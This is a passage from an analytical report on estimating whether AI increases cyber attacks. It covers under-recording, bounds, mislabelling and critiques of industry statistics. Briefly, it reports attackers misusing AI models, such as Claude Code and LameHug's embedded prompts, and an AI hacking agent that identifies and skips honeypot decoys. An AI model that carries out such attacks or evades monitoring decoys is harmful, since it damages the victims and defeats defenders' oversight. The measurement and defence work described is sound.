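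The counts can't determine both the overall level of illness (α₀) and the overall level of reporting (β₀). The team therefore based its prior for β₀ on the World Health Organization's estimates that Brazil had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years studied. The prior centres on a detection rate of 88%, with a 95% range of about 70% to 96%, which the team deliberately made wider than the WHO's figures suggested. The model estimated that regions with the slowest treatment recorded cases at about two-thirds the rate of those with the fastest, and that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unrecorded nationally.

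Stoner and colleagues tested what happens when the prior is wrong, using simulated data with a true reporting rate of 50%. A fairly loose prior centred on 65% still gave good predictions, and the estimated rate moved towards the truth. A narrow prior far from the truth produced 95% intervals that contained the true counts much less than 95% of the time. A narrow prior would cause the same problem with cyber attacks. An analyst who has 600 recorded attacks and is sure that they make up 14% to 16% of the total will estimate 3,750 to 4,286 attacks. If the true share is 30%, there were 2,000. A range of 10% to 40% would have given an estimate of 1,500 to 6,000, which includes the true count.

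In further simulations, including some complete counts reduced the uncertainty more than using a stronger prior did. For ransomware, records seized from gangs such as Hive come closest to complete counts, though each set covers only one gang.

Fitting the model also doesn't show which equation a variable belongs in. This is a serious problem for measuring AI uplift, because AI belongs in both. Attackers' AI may raise λ, and defenders' AI may raise q by finding intrusions that people missed. An analyst who puts "AI adoption" only in the equation for attacks will count improvements in detection as uplift.

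Bradshaw and Blei's study shows how much the answer can depend on a model's priors. Reports of sexual assault at 1,973 US colleges rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students changed little. Their model suggests that reporting rates increased. But its priors allow a college's reporting rate to vary by roughly 40% from year to year and its true incidence by only about 10%, so the model attributes most of any rise in reports to a higher reporting rate unless the data strongly contradict this. That may well be right, since there were public campaigns at the time. But if the two limits were reversed, the model would attribute most of the same rise to an increase in assaults.

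### Regressions on recorded rates

Researchers often use recorded crime rates in regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another. In *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models*, Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and Brunton-Smith (2023) examine how under-recording and random differences in recording between areas affect the results. They find that how much these errors distort the results varies greatly with the setting.

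Suppose each additional 10% of staff working remotely adds 20 attacks per 1,000 firms, and the data contain 15% of attacks. The regression will estimate 3 additional attacks instead of 20. If the researcher uses the logarithm of the attack rate, a constant recorded share shifts every value by the same amount, so the estimated *percentage* effect is correct. But firms with more remote staff may also monitor their networks more closely and so record a larger share of attacks. If remote work raises attacks by 10% and the recorded share by 5%, the regression will estimate a rise of 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155).

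When the recorded attack rate is the supposed cause, underreporting can make its estimated effect too large. If each additional attack per 1,000 firms raises insurance premiums by £5 but only 15% of attacks are recorded, a regression will give an increase of about £33 for each additional recorded attack per 1,000 firms. Random differences between industries in the share recorded pull the estimate towards zero instead. If the logarithm of that share varies as much between industries as the logarithm of the true attack rate, a regression on the logarithm of the recorded rate will give half the real effect.

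Random error is easier to handle, but errors in crime data are rarely random. *Measurement Error in Criminal Justice Data* describes them as systematic and often related to the policies under study. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) finds no basis for treating errors as random when comparing burglary rates between cities or years. For researchers who can't remove the error, Pina Sanchez, Brunton-Smith and Buil-Gil (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Measurement Error in Police Recorded Crime Rates*, offer rcme, a software package that reruns a regression under different assumptions about the error. This can expose weak results that hold only if recording was nearly perfect.

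### Bounds

An analyst who can't defend a probability distribution for the share of incidents recorded can calculate bounds instead. In this approach, developed by the economist Charles Manski, the analyst starts from weak assumptions, reports the full range of answers they allow, and then shows how much each further assumption narrows that range.

Suppose a database contains 600 attacks from a baseline year and 780 from a later one, an increase of 30%, and the share of attacks recorded is known only to be between 10% and 20% in each year. The actual number of attacks was then between 3,000 and 6,000 in the first year and between 3,900 and 7,800 in the second. The true ratio lies between 3,900 / 6,000 = 0.65 and 7,800 / 3,000 = 2.6, so attacks may have fallen by as much as 35% or risen by as much as 160%. Knowing only the range of recording rates gives no reason to think the middle of this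 range is more likely than the ends.

If the share changed by at most 10% of its value, for example from 15% to between 13.5% and 16.5%, then by the earlier ratio formula the true ratio is between 1.3 / 1.1 = 1.18 and 1.3 / 0.9 = 1.44.

| What the analyst knows about the recorded share | Attacks in the first year | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Between 10% and 20% in each year | 3,000–6,000 | 0.65–2.6 |
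| Exactly 15% in the first year, 10–20% in the second | 4,000 | 0.98–1.95 |
| Level unknown, changed by at most 10% | 600 or more | 1.18–1.44 |
| Between 10% and 20%, changed by at most 10% | 3,000–6,000 | 1.18–1.44 |

Knowing the exact reporting rate in the first year isn't enough to tell whether attacks rose or fell, because the rate may have since changed. Limiting how much the rate could have changed is enough, even if the rate itself is unknown. A study that asks the same groups of victims the same questions every year is therefore more useful for measuring growth than one excellent estimate of the reporting rate. The number of additional attacks still depends on the rate itself, and in the last row that number could be anywhere from 600 to 2,400.

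However, the 10% limit needs evidence. Among Australian identity crime victims, the official reporting rate rose by 26% in a single year, and among malware victims it fell by 26%. Some of that may be sampling error, but with a limit of 26% the true ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.76, which barely rules out no growth. A useful check is to calculate how large a change in the reporting rate would explain the whole increase. Here it would take a 30% rise, for instance from 15% to 19.5%. If that is plausible, the higher count isn't enough to conclude that attacks increased.

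Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, apply limits of this kind to gun laws in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Nobody can observe what crime rates would have been without the laws, so Manski and Pepper limit how much those rates could have differed between years and between states. Under some limits, the data don't show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. Under other limits, they find increases in some crimes and decreases in others. A single estimate would have hidden how much the answer depended on the assumptions.

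Bounds can also allow for mistakes in the surveys that supply reporting rates. *Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime* considers both victims who leave out crimes and respondents who describe crimes that didn't happen. Its range for the dark figure in England and Wales, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0 to 0.774 under the weakest assumptions and 0.351 to about 0.41 under much stronger ones.

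### From a corrected count to an uplift estimate

Dividing 600 and 780 by the same 15% gives 4,000 and 5,200 attacks, which look like measurements but contain the assumption that recording didn't change. An uplift estimate should keep that assumption visible and allow for growth that would have happened without AI. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

1 + uplift = observed ratio / (growth without AI × change in recorded share)

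where both terms in the denominator are ratios, so 1.10 means a 10% rise. The analyst chooses a plausible distribution for each, draws thousands of combinations at random and calculates the uplift for each one. The following inputs are invented:

| Quantity | Central value | 95% range | Part of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio, allowing for chance | 1.30 | 1.17–1.45 | 27% |
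| Change in recorded share | 1.00 | 0.91–1.10 | 23% |
| Growth without AI | 1.10 | 0.95–1.27 | 51% |

The central estimate is an uplift of 18%, with a 95% range from −4% to 45%. There is about a 94% probability that AI raised attacks at all, and about a 44% probability that it raised them by more than 20%. A policymaker deciding whether uplift has passed 20% would learn much more from these two probabilities than from the central estimate.

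In this simulation, the analyst should draw the first year's recorded share and then a change from it, with a range based on repeated surveys or known changes in the law. The same police force, forms and habits produce both years' records, so a year with a low share usually follows another one. Drawing the two shares independently is an easy mistake that ignores this link. If both come from a range of 10% to 20%, the true ratio has a 95% range of 0.76 to 2.2 before allowing for any other uncertainty.

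In this example, uncertainty about growth without AI accounts for half of the variance in the uplift estimate. Even if the recorded share were known exactly, the range would narrow only to between −1% and 42%, so better reporting data alone would not be enough to tell whether the uplift was large or close to zero.

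## How reliably can an attack be identified as AI-driven?

Investigators can label an attack as AI-assisted only if they find evidence of AI use, and many uses leave none, so a direct count of AI-assisted attacks will miss some. Even a complete count would include attacks that would have happened anyway, so researchers would still need to estimate how much attacks would have grown without AI.

### Evidence of AI use

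The most direct evidence comes from the companies that run AI models, because they can read what an attacker asked a model to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse of their services. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. An investigator working for one of the victims might have seen the commands run on the victim's systems, but not the prompts that led to them.

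AI companies' misuse reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is. A company finds only some of the misuse on its service and often can't see whether an attack succeeded. The number of accounts it bans can rise just because it gets better at finding misuse, and one attacker may have many accounts.

Attackers can avoid commercial AI services by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer then has no logs of how the model is used. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks, 600 of them through commercial services that detect a fifth of the misuse, or 120 cases. If half of those 600 attacks move to open-weight models, the services detect only 60 cases, although attackers still use AI in 1,000 attacks.

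Investigators sometimes capture malware that contains prompts for a language model. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) describes one such program, LameHug, which Russian state-backed hackers used to search for and collect documents in Ukraine. Prompts inside a program leave little doubt that the attack used AI. The style of the code is weaker evidence, because ordinary programmers now use AI too, so an attacker who copies a public tool may be running AI-written code without having used AI.

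Another clue is the use of a known agent framework, a program that lets a model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Some frameworks leave recognisable traces, and Britain's cyber security agency has observed them in attacks, but companies also use them to test their own defences. Speed and volume are even less reliable clues, because ordinary scripts have for decades scanned the internet faster than any person could.

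### The 3AM attack on British schools

The timing of commands can be more informative than their speed. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* analyses an attack on UK schools by an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, ran it with one part changed 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it for a different tool after another 47 seconds. The delay before each of nine retries was between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker changed the command, while moving on to a new task took minutes.

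A person would normally take longer to rewrite something completely than to make a small correction. Baciu therefore thinks a person may have chosen the tasks while a language model handled the retries. The commands also contained a port number and a login method that didn't match the target backup software's documentation, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory.

Human attackers also get port numbers wrong, and they could paste in prepared variants of a command at the same pace. Together the clues are persuasive, but nobody knows how often the same pattern appears in attacks without AI. Baciu had no access to the attacker's machine, so could not tell which model was used or whether a person was copying text to and from it. An attacker could also hide the pattern by adding random delays.

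Terms for attacks involving AI vary. Baciu calls an attack "AI-assisted" only if human developers used AI to speed up their work on the tools, and has separate names for malware that a model wrote and intrusions that a model carries out. A broader definition of "AI-assisted" covers any use of AI by the attacker and includes all three, so a count based on the narrow definition will be lower.

AI use before the attack, or away from the victim's network, usually leaves no trace. An attacker can ask a model to research a company's staff, translate an email, explain how a backup system works or sort through stolen files. The victim sees only a well-written email, which a fluent speaker could have written. Investigators are therefore more likely to notice AI when a model makes mistakes on the victim's machines than when it helps a careful attacker prepare.

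### What the published counts measure

Several widely reported figures seem to show that most attacks involve AI or that its use in attacks is spreading quickly. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (October 2026) and a Proofpoint survey (July 2026) rely on what people at affected organisations believe. CrowdStrike, a security company, counted attacks by groups that use AI. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that the MIT Sloan business school later withdrew, did much the same for ransomware.

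| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 84% | Victims who said attackers exploited AI in some way | 1,200 professionals at organisations hit by ransomware |
| Proofpoint | 65% | Victims who said AI made the attack more effective | Affected organisations in a survey of 953 professionals |
| CrowdStrike | +89% | Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" | Growth from 2024 to 2025, not a share |
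| Siegel and colleagues | 81% | Attacks by eight groups linked to AI | 2,811 attacks by ten groups |
| FBI | 0.4% | Complaints that mentioned AI | 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 |

Semperis presents its 84% as a share of attacks, while CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes it as a share of surveyed victims. The two shares can differ a lot because many victims had more than one attack. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If every victim had three attacks and a random 46% of all attacks involved AI, 84% of victims would have had at least one attack involving AI.

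The figure also seems to mix two kinds of attack. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure may be their sum. If so, less than half of it concerns attackers who used their own AI. An intruder who tricks a company's chatbot into handing over files exploits a new weakness, but may not need AI to do it.

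Semperis sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. Semperis (2026) announced the results under a headline about "Increases in AI-Driven Attacks", but a single year's figure of 84% can't show an increase. The respondents were also in a poor position to judge whether attackers used AI, since victims rarely see attackers at work. The gap between 84% and the FBI's 0.4% probably has more to do with how each organisation collected its data than with ransomware.

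Incident responders, who examine the victims' machines, seem less alarmed. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that S-RM, a firm that handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, considers companies' own insecure use of AI a more pressing problem than autonomous AI attacks. That is a judgement about priorities, though, and S-RM's investigators would also not notice if a chatbot had translated an email.

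Proofpoint asked ransomware victims whether AI had made the attack more effective, but to know that, a victim would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) quotes Proofpoint as calling evidence of AI involvement "the norm, not the exception". However, the methods it lists, such as malicious links (in 47% of incidents) and attachments (46%), were common long before chatbots. Proofpoint also sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI has improved phishing.

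The claim that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled comes from CrowdStrike's reported increase of 89%. That figure covers attacks by adversaries that use AI, whether or not they used it in the attack. Suppose 100 groups carry out ten attacks each every year, and analysts know that 10 of the groups use AI in the first year and 19 in the second. Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" then rise from 100 to 190, a 90% increase, even though the total stays at 1,000 and the nine additional groups may have been using AI all along.

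CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the threat, but its description is restrained. Palmer reports that CrowdStrike found attackers mostly use AI to improve existing methods, and that LameHug was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

### The withdrawn MIT paper

Siegel and colleagues wrote in their summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". That figure comes from the 2,272 of 2,811 attacks (80.83%) that they attributed to "threat actors utilizing AI". They counted every attack by such a group, even if the attack itself showed no sign of AI.

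The 2,811 attacks are exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks that the paper lists for ten groups under the heading "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors", so they are not a sample of all ransomware either. The 2,272 are the attacks by eight of those groups, all but Play and Medusa. The 81% is therefore those eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups that the researchers had themselves selected as associated with AI. The same calculation for 2023 gives 82%, so by this measure the AI-driven share of ransomware fell slightly in 2024.

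The paper also treats ordinary automation as AI. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread by themselves in 2017, as "AI-powered", and cites LockBit's ability to turn off antivirus software as an example of AI-powered evasion. A program can spread itself and turn off antivirus software by following fixed instructions. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

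MIT Sloan withdrew its paper on AI-driven ransomware after security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. In Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont argues that incident responders still trace attacks to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that AI wasn't running most attacks, but it doesn't rule out AI as an aid, since someone who stole a password may have used a chatbot to write the phishing email.

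### How wrong labels distort the count

The earlier formula for false survey answers also applies to labels. Let a be the true share of attacks that are AI-assisted, s the share of those that investigators recognise, and f the share of other attacks that they wrongly label as AI-assisted. The measured share is

m = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose AI plays a part in 5% of 10,000 attacks, and investigators wrongly label 5% of the others. The table shows what happens if they get better at recognising AI:

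| AI cases recognised | Correctly labelled (of 500) | Wrongly labelled (of 9,500) | Total labelled | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 475 | 775 | 7.75% |
| 90% | 450 | 475 | 925 | 9.25% |

The measured share rises by 19% even though the attacks do not change. Even the first row's share is above the true 5% because, as with rare crimes in surveys, more cases are falsely counted than missed. About 61% of the attacks labelled as AI-assisted in that row did not involve AI.

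An analyst who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

a = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the first row, this gives (0.0775 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 5%, which is correct. But correcting with an outdated recognition rate can distort the trend more than not correcting at all. If the analyst applies the old 60% to the new measured share of 9.25%, the estimate is 7.7%. AI use then appears to have grown by 55%, compared with 19% in the raw labels.

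The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-label rate f when AI-assisted attacks are rare. With a measured share of 7.75% and a recognition rate s of 60%, an f of 3% implies that 8.3% of attacks are AI-assisted, while an f of 7% implies 1.4%. If the assumed f is larger than the measured share, the estimate is negative. If investigators label attacks as AI-assisted equally often whether or not AI was used, the labels contain no information about AI use, and the formula divides by zero because s equals f.

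Investigators could estimate the false-label rate, f, by applying today's criteria to attacks from 2019 without knowing which cases were old. Hardly any attackers used generative AI then, so nearly every AI label on an old case would be a mistake. Measuring a false-label rate of 5% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 old cases. The rate for current attacks might be higher, because more of the code that attackers copy is now AI-written.

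The MIT paper's criteria would do badly in such a test. Siegel and colleagues give Maze, REvil and Conti as examples of AI-powered ransomware, but all three groups had shut down before ChatGPT's release.

Estimating s requires attacks that are known to involve AI. After the victims' investigators have labelled their cases, an AI company could tell them which ones appear in its logs. However, the attacks that companies catch may be those that a model mostly carried out, which are probably easier to recognise. The estimate of s would then be too high, and the corrected share of AI-assisted attacks too low. Exercises in which hired testers attack a network with or without AI would avoid this problem, but testers may not behave like criminals.

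Nobody has measured how often victims recognise AI-driven attacks or how often they wrongly identify other attacks as AI-driven. If every victim of an AI-driven attack recognised it and half of the other victims wrongly reported one, Semperis's 84% would correspond to a true share of 68%. If 80% of the other victims wrongly reported one, the true share would be 20%.

### The attributable fraction

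Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask how many cases of a disease smoking has caused, since some smokers would have fallen ill anyway. They use the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause. For AI and cyber attacks it is

attributable fraction = (incidents with AI − incidents without AI) / incidents with AI

If 1,200 incidents occur now and 1,000 would have occurred without attackers' AI, the attributable fraction is 200 / 1,200, or 16.7%. The uplift over the baseline is 200 / 1,000, or 20%.

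To get from a count of AI-assisted incidents to the attributable fraction, an analyst needs to know how much AI helps. Let A be the share of incidents that are AI-assisted, and R the number of incidents that AI users cause divided by the number they would have caused without it. If their use of AI doesn't affect other attackers, then

attributable fraction = A × (1 − 1/R)

Suppose investigators have established beyond doubt that 40% of incidents are AI-assisted:

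| Effect of AI on the attackers who use it | R | Attributable fraction | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of success rises from 5% to 6% | 1.2 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| The same, with 50% more attempts | 1.8 | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| They would have caused no incidents without it | – | 40% | 67% |

So even with a perfect count of AI-assisted incidents, the uplift could still be anywhere from zero to 67%. If the 84% figure were correct for all ransomware incidents, the range would be zero to 525%.

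Greenberg reports that Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, says AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it. Better phishing alone could raise the number of incidents. For example, if half of all ransomware incidents began with phishing and AI increased the number of successful phishing attempts by 20%, total incidents would rise by 10%, provided the later steps stayed the same and the gangs had enough people to follow up on every break-in.

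Experiments can estimate part of R. A company could send its staff randomly assigned test emails, some written by people and some by AI, and compare the click rates. Detecting an increase from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 emails of each kind. Researchers can also give half of a group of testers access to AI and compare how many in each half complete a simulated break-in. These trials measure the chance of success, but not whether criminals would make more attempts or choose different victims.

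If investigators seized enough of the gangs' own records, they could compare how many attacks each gang attempted before and after it adopted AI. Records from gangs that had not adopted AI would indicate how much activity was changing without it. But a gang may adopt AI because it is already expanding, in which case growth it had planned anyway would look like an effect of AI.

Judging incidents one at a time is harder. The 3AM affiliate used ordinary Windows tools and public software, so a skilled person could have carried out the same attack without an AI model. A less patient attacker might have given up after the third failed command. Whether AI caused the incident therefore depends on the attacker's skill and patience, which Baciu could not learn from the commands.

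## Which tests separate more attacks from better detection?

In 2014, police in England and Wales recorded 740,802 violent offences, 21% more than the 614,410 of the year before. Official statisticians concluded that this apparent rise reflected changes in recording rather than more violence. That year the police inspectorate had found that forces failed to record a third of the violent offences they should have recorded, and the forces responded by recording more of them. The Office for National Statistics (2015) compared the police figures with sources that did not depend on police record-keeping, or hardly did:

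| Measure of violence | Change |
|---|---|
| Offences recorded by police | +21% |
| Incidents in the national crime survey | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| Hospital admissions for assault, year to March 2014 | −5% |
| Serious violence treated at a sample of emergency departments | −10% |
| Homicides | −7% |

Better recording could also have explained the whole rise. Police had been recording about 67% of the violent offences reported to them, and an increase to 81% would have produced all of the additional records. An increase of that size was plausible, since the Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015) reports that the proportion of all crimes recorded rose from 70% to just above 80% in a single year. More victims of domestic abuse had probably also come forward.

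Better recording explains less of the later rise. WiredGov's *Crime in England and Wales, year ending September 2015* gives a further 27% rise in recorded violence, which puts the total about 42% above its 2013 level, again with no significant change in the survey. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, puts the recorded share of violent offences at 66.9% in 2014 and 93.6% in 2023–25. Even if all of that improvement had come by September 2015, it would have raised the count by only 40%. The rest could be due to more victims reporting, changes in the counting rules or more violence. Some of the later rise may have been real, because homicide, which changes in recording do not affect, was at a five-year high by 2016, according to Crest Advisory.

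Analysts can apply the same reasoning to cyber attacks. Six tests are available, and each fails in its own way.

### Decoys with fixed sensitivity

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to get into it is an attacker. If the number of decoys, their software and the rules for counting an attack all stay the same, a rise in the count can't come from victims becoming more alert or more willing to report. For example, if a hundred unchanged decoys log 5,000 break-in attempts one year and 6,000 the next, that is evidence that attempts rose by 20%. The count doesn't show whether more of those attempts succeed against real, defended companies.

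Agreement between such instruments is best understood for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) compared ten datasets from 2019 to mid-2023. Some came from honeypots, which pose as the badly configured servers that attackers use to bounce and amplify traffic. Others came from network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused internet addresses that receive stray replies from machines under attack. The rest came from companies that carry or filter traffic.

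The instruments recorded the same large changes but differed on smaller ones. All five series on bounced attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021. But no two of them moved together throughout, and in 2023 the honeypot networks AmpPot and Hopscotch showed opposite trends, although they measure the same kind of attack in the same way. For attacks sent directly to the target, four series rose over the whole period and one fell slightly. The four honeypot and telescope datasets together recorded 28.5 million targets (counting an address once for each day it was attacked), and only 0.55% of these appeared in all four. The overlap is small largely because honeypots and telescopes pick up different types of attack. The two honeypot networks had about 57% of their targets in common.

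An analyst with one honeypot network could therefore have recognised the surge of 2020 but could not have relied on the network to detect a 20% change. Counts also depend on how an attack is defined. Hiesgen and colleagues cite earlier work in which different definitions changed the number of targets by 15% to 45%, so a honeypot's sensitivity is no longer fixed if its owner updates the software halfway through a series.

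Attackers can also learn to avoid honeypots, the decoy systems used to record attacks. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI hacking agent that identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% without them. Suppose a set of honeypots logs 900 attacks by people and 100 by AI agents in one year. The next year people launch 900 again and agents launch 600, but the agents recognise and skip 97% of the honeypots. The honeypots log 900 + 18 = 918 attacks, 8% fewer than the year before, although the actual number rose by 50%.

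Honeypots may at least help label attacks as AI-assisted. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that hold back passwords and keys until the attacker does something revealing, such as writing a short justification for a change to the system. They correctly identified the attacking AI model, out of 15, about 90% of the time, using its wording and the name it gave when asked. Agents told to give a false name could still be identified from their writing. But counting AI-assisted attacks requires distinguishing a model from a person, which is a different task from telling 15 known models apart. Decoy servers also don't capture phishing emails that attackers wrote with a chatbot.

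### Outcomes that are hard to hide

Homicide counts were useful in 2014 because a body is hard to overlook. The nearest cyber equivalents are days-long outages at hospitals, ports or large retailers. Patients and customers notice these whatever the victim reports, so better monitoring hardly changes the count. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* proposes measuring cybersecurity in general mainly by harm, including financial losses, disruption and physical damage, instead of by figures such as the number of flaws researchers discover.

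Severe outcomes are rare, so real changes in their number are hard to distinguish from chance. The 7% fall in homicides, from 552 to 515, was within the range of chance, but it still ruled out a 21% rise, which would have meant about 666 homicides. An analyst would need about 430 long outages in the baseline year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise. The number of long outages also depends on how well victims are prepared, so it can fall while attacks increase if more hospitals keep usable backups. Data theft causes no outage, so a rise in espionage would not show up in outage counts.

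Insurance claims are more numerous, and policyholders have a strong reason to file them. As with security vendors' counts of attacks, the analyst has to divide by the number of customers. Changes in policy terms also affect claims. An insurer that raises its deductible from $10,000 to $50,000 stops receiving claims for $30,000 incidents, and one that excludes attacks by foreign states will pay out less after the next such attack. If premiums rise and the safest companies drop their cover, claims per policy go up even if the number of attacks stays the same.

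There is little public evidence of this kind. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) reviewed indicators of harm and found that only insurance payouts for catastrophic cyber incidents were clearly falling. It also counted the states of emergency that governments declared over cyber attacks, and found none before 2015 and a growing number since. But governments declared most of these over the attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network in the US, so the count measures how many authorities one incident affected more than how many incidents there were.

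### The gap between surveys and records

If recorded incidents rise and a victimisation survey's estimate doesn't, the likely cause is more reporting or better recording. An analyst can track this by dividing the recorded number by the survey's estimate each year. In the Australian figures on identity crime, the number of victims fell by 8% while official reports would have risen by about 17%. An analyst using the ratio would have seen immediately that the rise was false.

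Comparing victim surveys with police reports works less well for cyber attacks than for violence, because victims of a cyber attack may not know it happened. Suppose intruders break into 1,000 companies every year, and better software raises the share of victims who notice from 40% to 60%. The survey then counts 50% more victims, and if they are as likely to report as before, the police also receive 50% more reports. The ratio between the two stays the same, as it would if attacks had risen by 50%. The comparison can therefore distinguish a rise in attacks from a rise in reporting, but not from better detection.

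Surveys are also slow to show a rise, and they are imprecise. In the crime survey for 2014, violence with injury fell by 14% and violence without injury rose by 10%, but neither change was statistically significant. The statisticians' case would have been much weaker without the hospital and homicide figures.

Over longer periods the survey itself may drift. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in a review of police data, gives the ratio of recorded crimes to survey crimes for a comparable set of offences:

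| Period | Recorded crimes per survey crime |
|---|---|
| 2006/07 | 0.87 |
| 2011/12 | 0.70 |
| Year to March 2013 | 0.68 |
| Year to March 2018 | 1.32 |
| Year to March 2023 | 1.93 |

By 2023 the police were recording nearly twice as many crimes as the survey found, which should be impossible if both measure the same thing. The ratio of police-recorded crimes to survey crimes had risen 2.8-fold in ten years. Better recording accounts for a factor of only 1.15, since audits of police forces show the recorded share of reported crime rising from 80.5% to 92.4%. The Office for National Statistics has looked at two other possible explanations, which are that third parties may report crimes that the survey misses and that the survey's response rate has been lower since the pandemic. Police also record some crimes that they shouldn't, but HMICFRS puts these at only 2.3%. Nobody has fully explained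 the gap. Response to the British cyber survey has fallen by about half since 2020, so a widening gap between that survey and official records would be just as hard to interpret.

### Severity

People are more likely to report serious crimes, and police have less discretion about whether to record them. Better recording should therefore add mostly minor cases to the statistics, while a general rise in crime should add cases of every kind. In 2014, recorded violence without injury rose by 26% and violence with injury by 15%, while homicides fell. The following year, violence without injury rose by 37%, but offences involving knives rose by 9% and those involving firearms by 4%. Both years are consistent with a large effect from better recording, though the knife and firearm figures could also reflect a smaller real increase in the second year.

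Here is an invented cyber example. There are 100 severe attacks a year, of which 90% reach the records, and 1,000 mild ones, of which 10% do:

| | Severe attacks recorded | Mild attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | 100 |
| 20% more attacks of both kinds | 108 | 120 |
| Victims report twice as many of the mild attacks | 90 | 200 |
| AI doubles the number of mild attacks | 90 | 200 |

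The last two rows are identical, so if AI mainly lets criminals attack many more small businesses for small sums, the real rise in attacks will look just like better reporting.

The test can also fail in the other direction, because some of the most serious attacks are among the hardest for victims to notice. New monitoring tools may uncover espionage that has gone on for a year, so better detection can add severe cases.

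Something similar happened with software vulnerabilities in 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not get access, these organisations more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures, and their disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. An analyst who expected better detection to add mostly minor flaws would have wrongly concluded that the software was getting worse.

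Exploitation gave a better answer than severity ratings. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, while the number they exploited did not change. A severity rating describes how much harm a flaw could do, whereas exploitation means someone has at least attempted harm. Analysts should likewise grade the severity of incidents by what happened, such as days of lost operation, rather than by how dangerous the intrusion looked.

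### Repeated capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates both the number of victims and the share that each list covers, so repeating it every year can show which of the two has changed. In the earlier example, the police knew of 60 victims and a response firm of 40, with 12 on both lists, for an estimated total of 200. Suppose the police list grows by 20% the next year:

| | Police | Response firm | On both | Estimated total |
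|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| 20% more attacks | 72 | 48 | 14.4 | 240 |
| Police hear of 36% of attacks instead of 30% | 72 | 40 | 14.4 | 200 |

The police list is the same in the last two rows. The rows differ in the share of the response firm's clients that the police also know about, which stays at 30% if attacks have increased and rises to 36% if reporting has increased.

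The Dutch ransomware lists had too few names in common for this method to work on a modest change. The honeypots in Hiesgen and colleagues' study shared millions of targets, so chance hardly affects the estimate. AmpPot and Hopscotch each recorded about 13.7 million targets of bounced attacks, nearly 8 million of them in common. This overlap implies about 24 million targets in total, compared with the 19.7 million that at least one of them recorded. From mid-2021 to mid-2022, AmpPot recorded most of the targets that Hopscotch did, which suggests that AmpPot's coverage was higher then than at other times and that its raw counts would overstate attacks in that year relative to others.

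But the lists are probably not independent. An attacker who bounces traffic off thousands of servers is likely to use decoys from both networks, while one who uses a few servers may use none from either, so 24 million is probably too low. For lists of victims, a new reporting law can change how strongly the lists depend on each other from one year to the next. As with the survey, the estimated total can also rise when attacks haven't, because victims who notice more intrusions can be more likely to end up on a list.

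### Attacks that AI helps much and little

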